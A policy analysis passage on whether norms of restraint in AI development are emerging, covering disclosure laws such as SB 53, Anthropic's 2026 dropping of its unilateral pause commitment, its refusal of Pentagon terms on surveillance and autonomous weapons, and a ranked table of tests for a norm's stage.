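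Company promises are easier to revoke than treaty commitments. Finland had to give notice before it could leave the landmine treaty, but a company can amend its own policy at any time without needing outside approval. Anthropic made a major revision to its safety policy in February 2026 and issued three more versions by 26 May, although small revisions may be harmless.

### Laws that bind developers

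Laws could make companies' restraint more durable, but hardly any binding law limits development itself. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all call for the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that these rules built on companies' voluntary frameworks.

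SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, but the company writes that framework itself and may change it if it publishes the new version with a justification. The European code comes closer to a limit, because companies that sign it promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. However, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and Meta declined to sign. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exempt research that stays inside the company.

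Laws imposing a duty of disclosure on AI companies have spread rapidly among the jurisdictions that matter most, as an analyst would find by counting AI laws the way researchers have counted bans on genome editing. Disclosure is a real norm and may have begun to cascade, but a company can fully meet this duty while training any model it wants.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic made the clearest promise of restraint of any leading AI company. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined AI Safety Levels, each with safeguards the company needed in place before it trained or released models above a certain capability. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

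Anthropic (2026) describes what it hoped would follow, which closely resembles the life cycle. Other companies would adopt similar policies in a "race to the top", the policies would become industry standards, and governments would turn some of them into law. The early results fit this pattern, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. This meant that three of the most important developers had accepted at least the idea of safety thresholds.

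On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the commitment to pause on its own. It gave three reasons:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** The company often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
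- **The political climate.** Governments had come to put competitiveness and growth first, and safety had made little headway in Washington.
- **The limits of acting alone.** Some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. Anthropic cited a RAND report that considers the highest level of security against theft by governments "currently not possible".

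The company emphasized competition more when speaking to journalists. It cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, as Firstpost reported. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. These explanations are compatible, since competition puts a company that acts alone at a disadvantage.

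Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now sets public goals, grades its own progress, and publishes a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The policy includes an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recounts that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded it had broken its word, and that some decided no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. This criticism is evidence that some people had expected Anthropic to keep the promise, but the critics he describes were mostly commentators. A cascade would also require objections from governments, customers or rival companies, though rivals had reason to welcome the change.

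Anthropic kept the policy while it was manageable. In May 2025 it activated the third level of safeguards, including filters to block help with biological weapons, and it says the burden was reasonable. It had deliberately left the higher levels mostly undefined, and it revised the policy before reaching them. The five European states that left the landmine treaty followed a similar pattern, keeping their commitment while it was manageable and then withdrawing.

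The form of Anthropic's excuse is somewhat encouraging for the norm. The company argued that it cannot reasonably stop alone, not that dangerous development is acceptable, and it still recommends stricter measures for everyone. It also explained itself at length when a short notice would have been enough. California's requirement that companies justify changes probably did not compel this explanation, because Anthropic complies with the state's laws mainly through a separate document. This fits the emergence stage, in which a norm has advocates and a few uneasy adopters. Among companies, the unconditional norm has lost ground and has been partly replaced by a conditional one, under which each would stop if the others did.

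In the same week, Anthropic showed a more costly form of restraint. The Defense Department wanted to use the company's models without two restrictions, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Common Dreams reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said the company would rather lose the work than give up the two safeguards, and that Trump ordered the government to cut ties with it. Anthropic refused when it could have agreed and profited, though its reputation with staff and customers may also have influenced the decision. The refusal is good evidence of how one company regards certain *uses* of AI, but it did not limit what the company develops.

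### Tests for movement

An observation is a good test of a norm's stage if it is likely when the norm has advanced and unlikely when it has not. The table ranks six tests by that standard, best first.

| Test | Emergence to cascade | Internalization | Looks like movement but is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conduct under temptation | A leading developer that could proceed and would gain from it stops while rivals continue, or feels bound to excuse itself for going on | Developers apply the limit as routine, and nobody proposes an exception | Delays caused by chip shortages, lack of money or technical failure |
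| 2. Reactions to a breach | Governments penalize their own companies or those of an ally | Even those who gained from the breach condemn it | Criticism aimed only at a rival country's companies |
| 3. Domestic law | The United States or China prohibits training past a defined point and stops a real project | The law survives a change of leadership, and companies do not lobby against it | Laws that only make companies publish their plans |
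| 4. Joint statements and treaties | Washington and Beijing publish matching texts that name a forbidden act, and other states with developers join | Members treat inspections as routine | One official's account of a conversation, or pledges by states without leading developers |
| 5. Company commitments | Most leading companies accept the same threshold and let outsiders decide when a model has crossed it | New companies adopt the threshold without pressure | Promises made before the capability exists |
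| 6. Speeches, votes and polls | States endorse a specific limit, and holdouts explain their refusal | There is little debate, and any challenge meets objections | Calls for "human control" that fit every policy, and polls that mention no cost |

Conduct under temptation comes first because it can be much stronger evidence than a supportive speech, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a norm of pausing has begun to cascade among developers. A costly, voluntary stop within a year might have a 30 percent chance of occurring if the norm is cascading and a 2 percent chance if it is not. Seeing one would raise the analyst's estimate from 10 to about 63 percent. A supportive speech from a state without developers might have an 80 percent chance of occurring if the norm is cascading and a 70 percent chance if it is not, so it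 would raise the estimate only to about 11 percent.

The absence of a costly stop is only weak evidence against a cascade. Using the same figures, a year without one lowers the estimate only from 10 to about 7 percent, because such stops are rare even during a cascade. An analyst who waits for one may recognize a cascade years late. In the meantime, the weaker tests are useful for deciding where to look.

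Under the first test, as with compliance rates, a case counts only if the actor was able and tempted to proceed. To apply the test, an analyst would need to investigate whether the company had the chips and staff for the next model, whether it lost customers by waiting, and whether it stopped training or only delayed the release. A company that withholds a model from the public while its own engineers use it has shown restraint only in selling it.

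A company's excuse for continuing development is weaker evidence of a norm of restraint than an actual stop. An excuse is the strongest evidence when the company accepts that it had a duty to stop and makes a concession to compensate for continuing, such as allowing inspectors in. A company concedes almost nothing by saying that safety is a priority.

Chip shortages make it hard to tell whether Chinese companies are following a norm of restraint. Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy with a license. That month the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access further, including access to computing power rented in other countries. If a Chinese developer trains smaller models than its American rivals next year, a shortage will explain that at least as well as a norm. The test would become informative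 if the developer still held back after the restrictions ended or after China made enough good chips of its own.

Promises made before a capability exists are harder to judge, because some of them have lasted. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit when neither superpower much wanted to put them there. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Putin denied any plan to deploy nuclear weapons in space and did not claim a right to do so, which suggests that a promise that required little sacrifice had become a rule Russia did not want to be seen breaking.

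Early promises may therefore be good policy, because they require little sacrifice at first and can make a later reversal embarrassing. But until keeping them requires more, they are poor evidence of a norm's stage, since governments and companies that don't intend to keep them can sign too. The Outer Space Treaty became better evidence only once a state had a possible use for the weapon. Anthropic faced a similar test in 2026 and did not keep its 2023 promise in its original form.

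Company thresholds will also remain a weak test until somebody can measure whether a model has crossed them. If Anthropic's own scientists cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, other companies cannot accuse Anthropic of crossing it, and a violator can honestly claim to be unsure. A norm of restraint could hardly cascade without a broadly accepted method of testing models, though the method would not itself be such a norm.

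There will be two modest tests in the next few months. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami. If both governments then published the rule Bessent described, in the same words, it would be a real advance on the Shenzhen talks, particularly if the text covered individual strikes as well as major operations. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its directive on autonomous weapons and ordered it to adopt AI faster (Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026)). If the revision removed the senior review of new weapons, that would be stronger evidence against the norm of human control than another speech would be in its favor.

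### Signs of regress

Norms on AI development could also weaken before they gain much support. One sign is that actors abandon a promise just as keeping it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic has done. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind also weakened their thresholds as their models came close to reaching them, and cited Anthropic as the precedent, that would resemble a small norm cascade in reverse.

A change of excuse from "We cannot stop alone" to "Nobody should stop" would be more serious, because speakers who had accepted that stopping might be right would now be disputing the norm's validity. Trump's opposition to global rules that might stifle AI is close to the second position. But the American government has not accepted a norm of restraint on development, so its opposition is a sign that the norm has not spread, rather than that it is in decline.

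Silence after a company drops a safety commitment would be a worse sign for the norm than criticism. When Anthropic dropped its commitment, people complained, and the company had expected to have to explain itself. If the next company to abandon a safety threshold does so in a footnote and nobody asks why, the expectation of restraint has probably faded.

Governments can also punish restraint instead of rewarding it, as the American government did when Anthropic refused to remove its two limits on military use. If other companies conclude that such limits are bad for business, they may stop proposing them, and outsiders would see only that the disputes had ended.

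For nuclear launch, the warning sign would be officials starting to argue that AI needs a larger role because there is so little time to decide. Missiles can arrive within minutes, and newer ones leave even less time. A government could say that a person remains "involved" because someone switched the system on. If it went further and argued that people are too slow to make the decision at all, it would be rejecting the only norm in this group that the United States and China have both put in writing.
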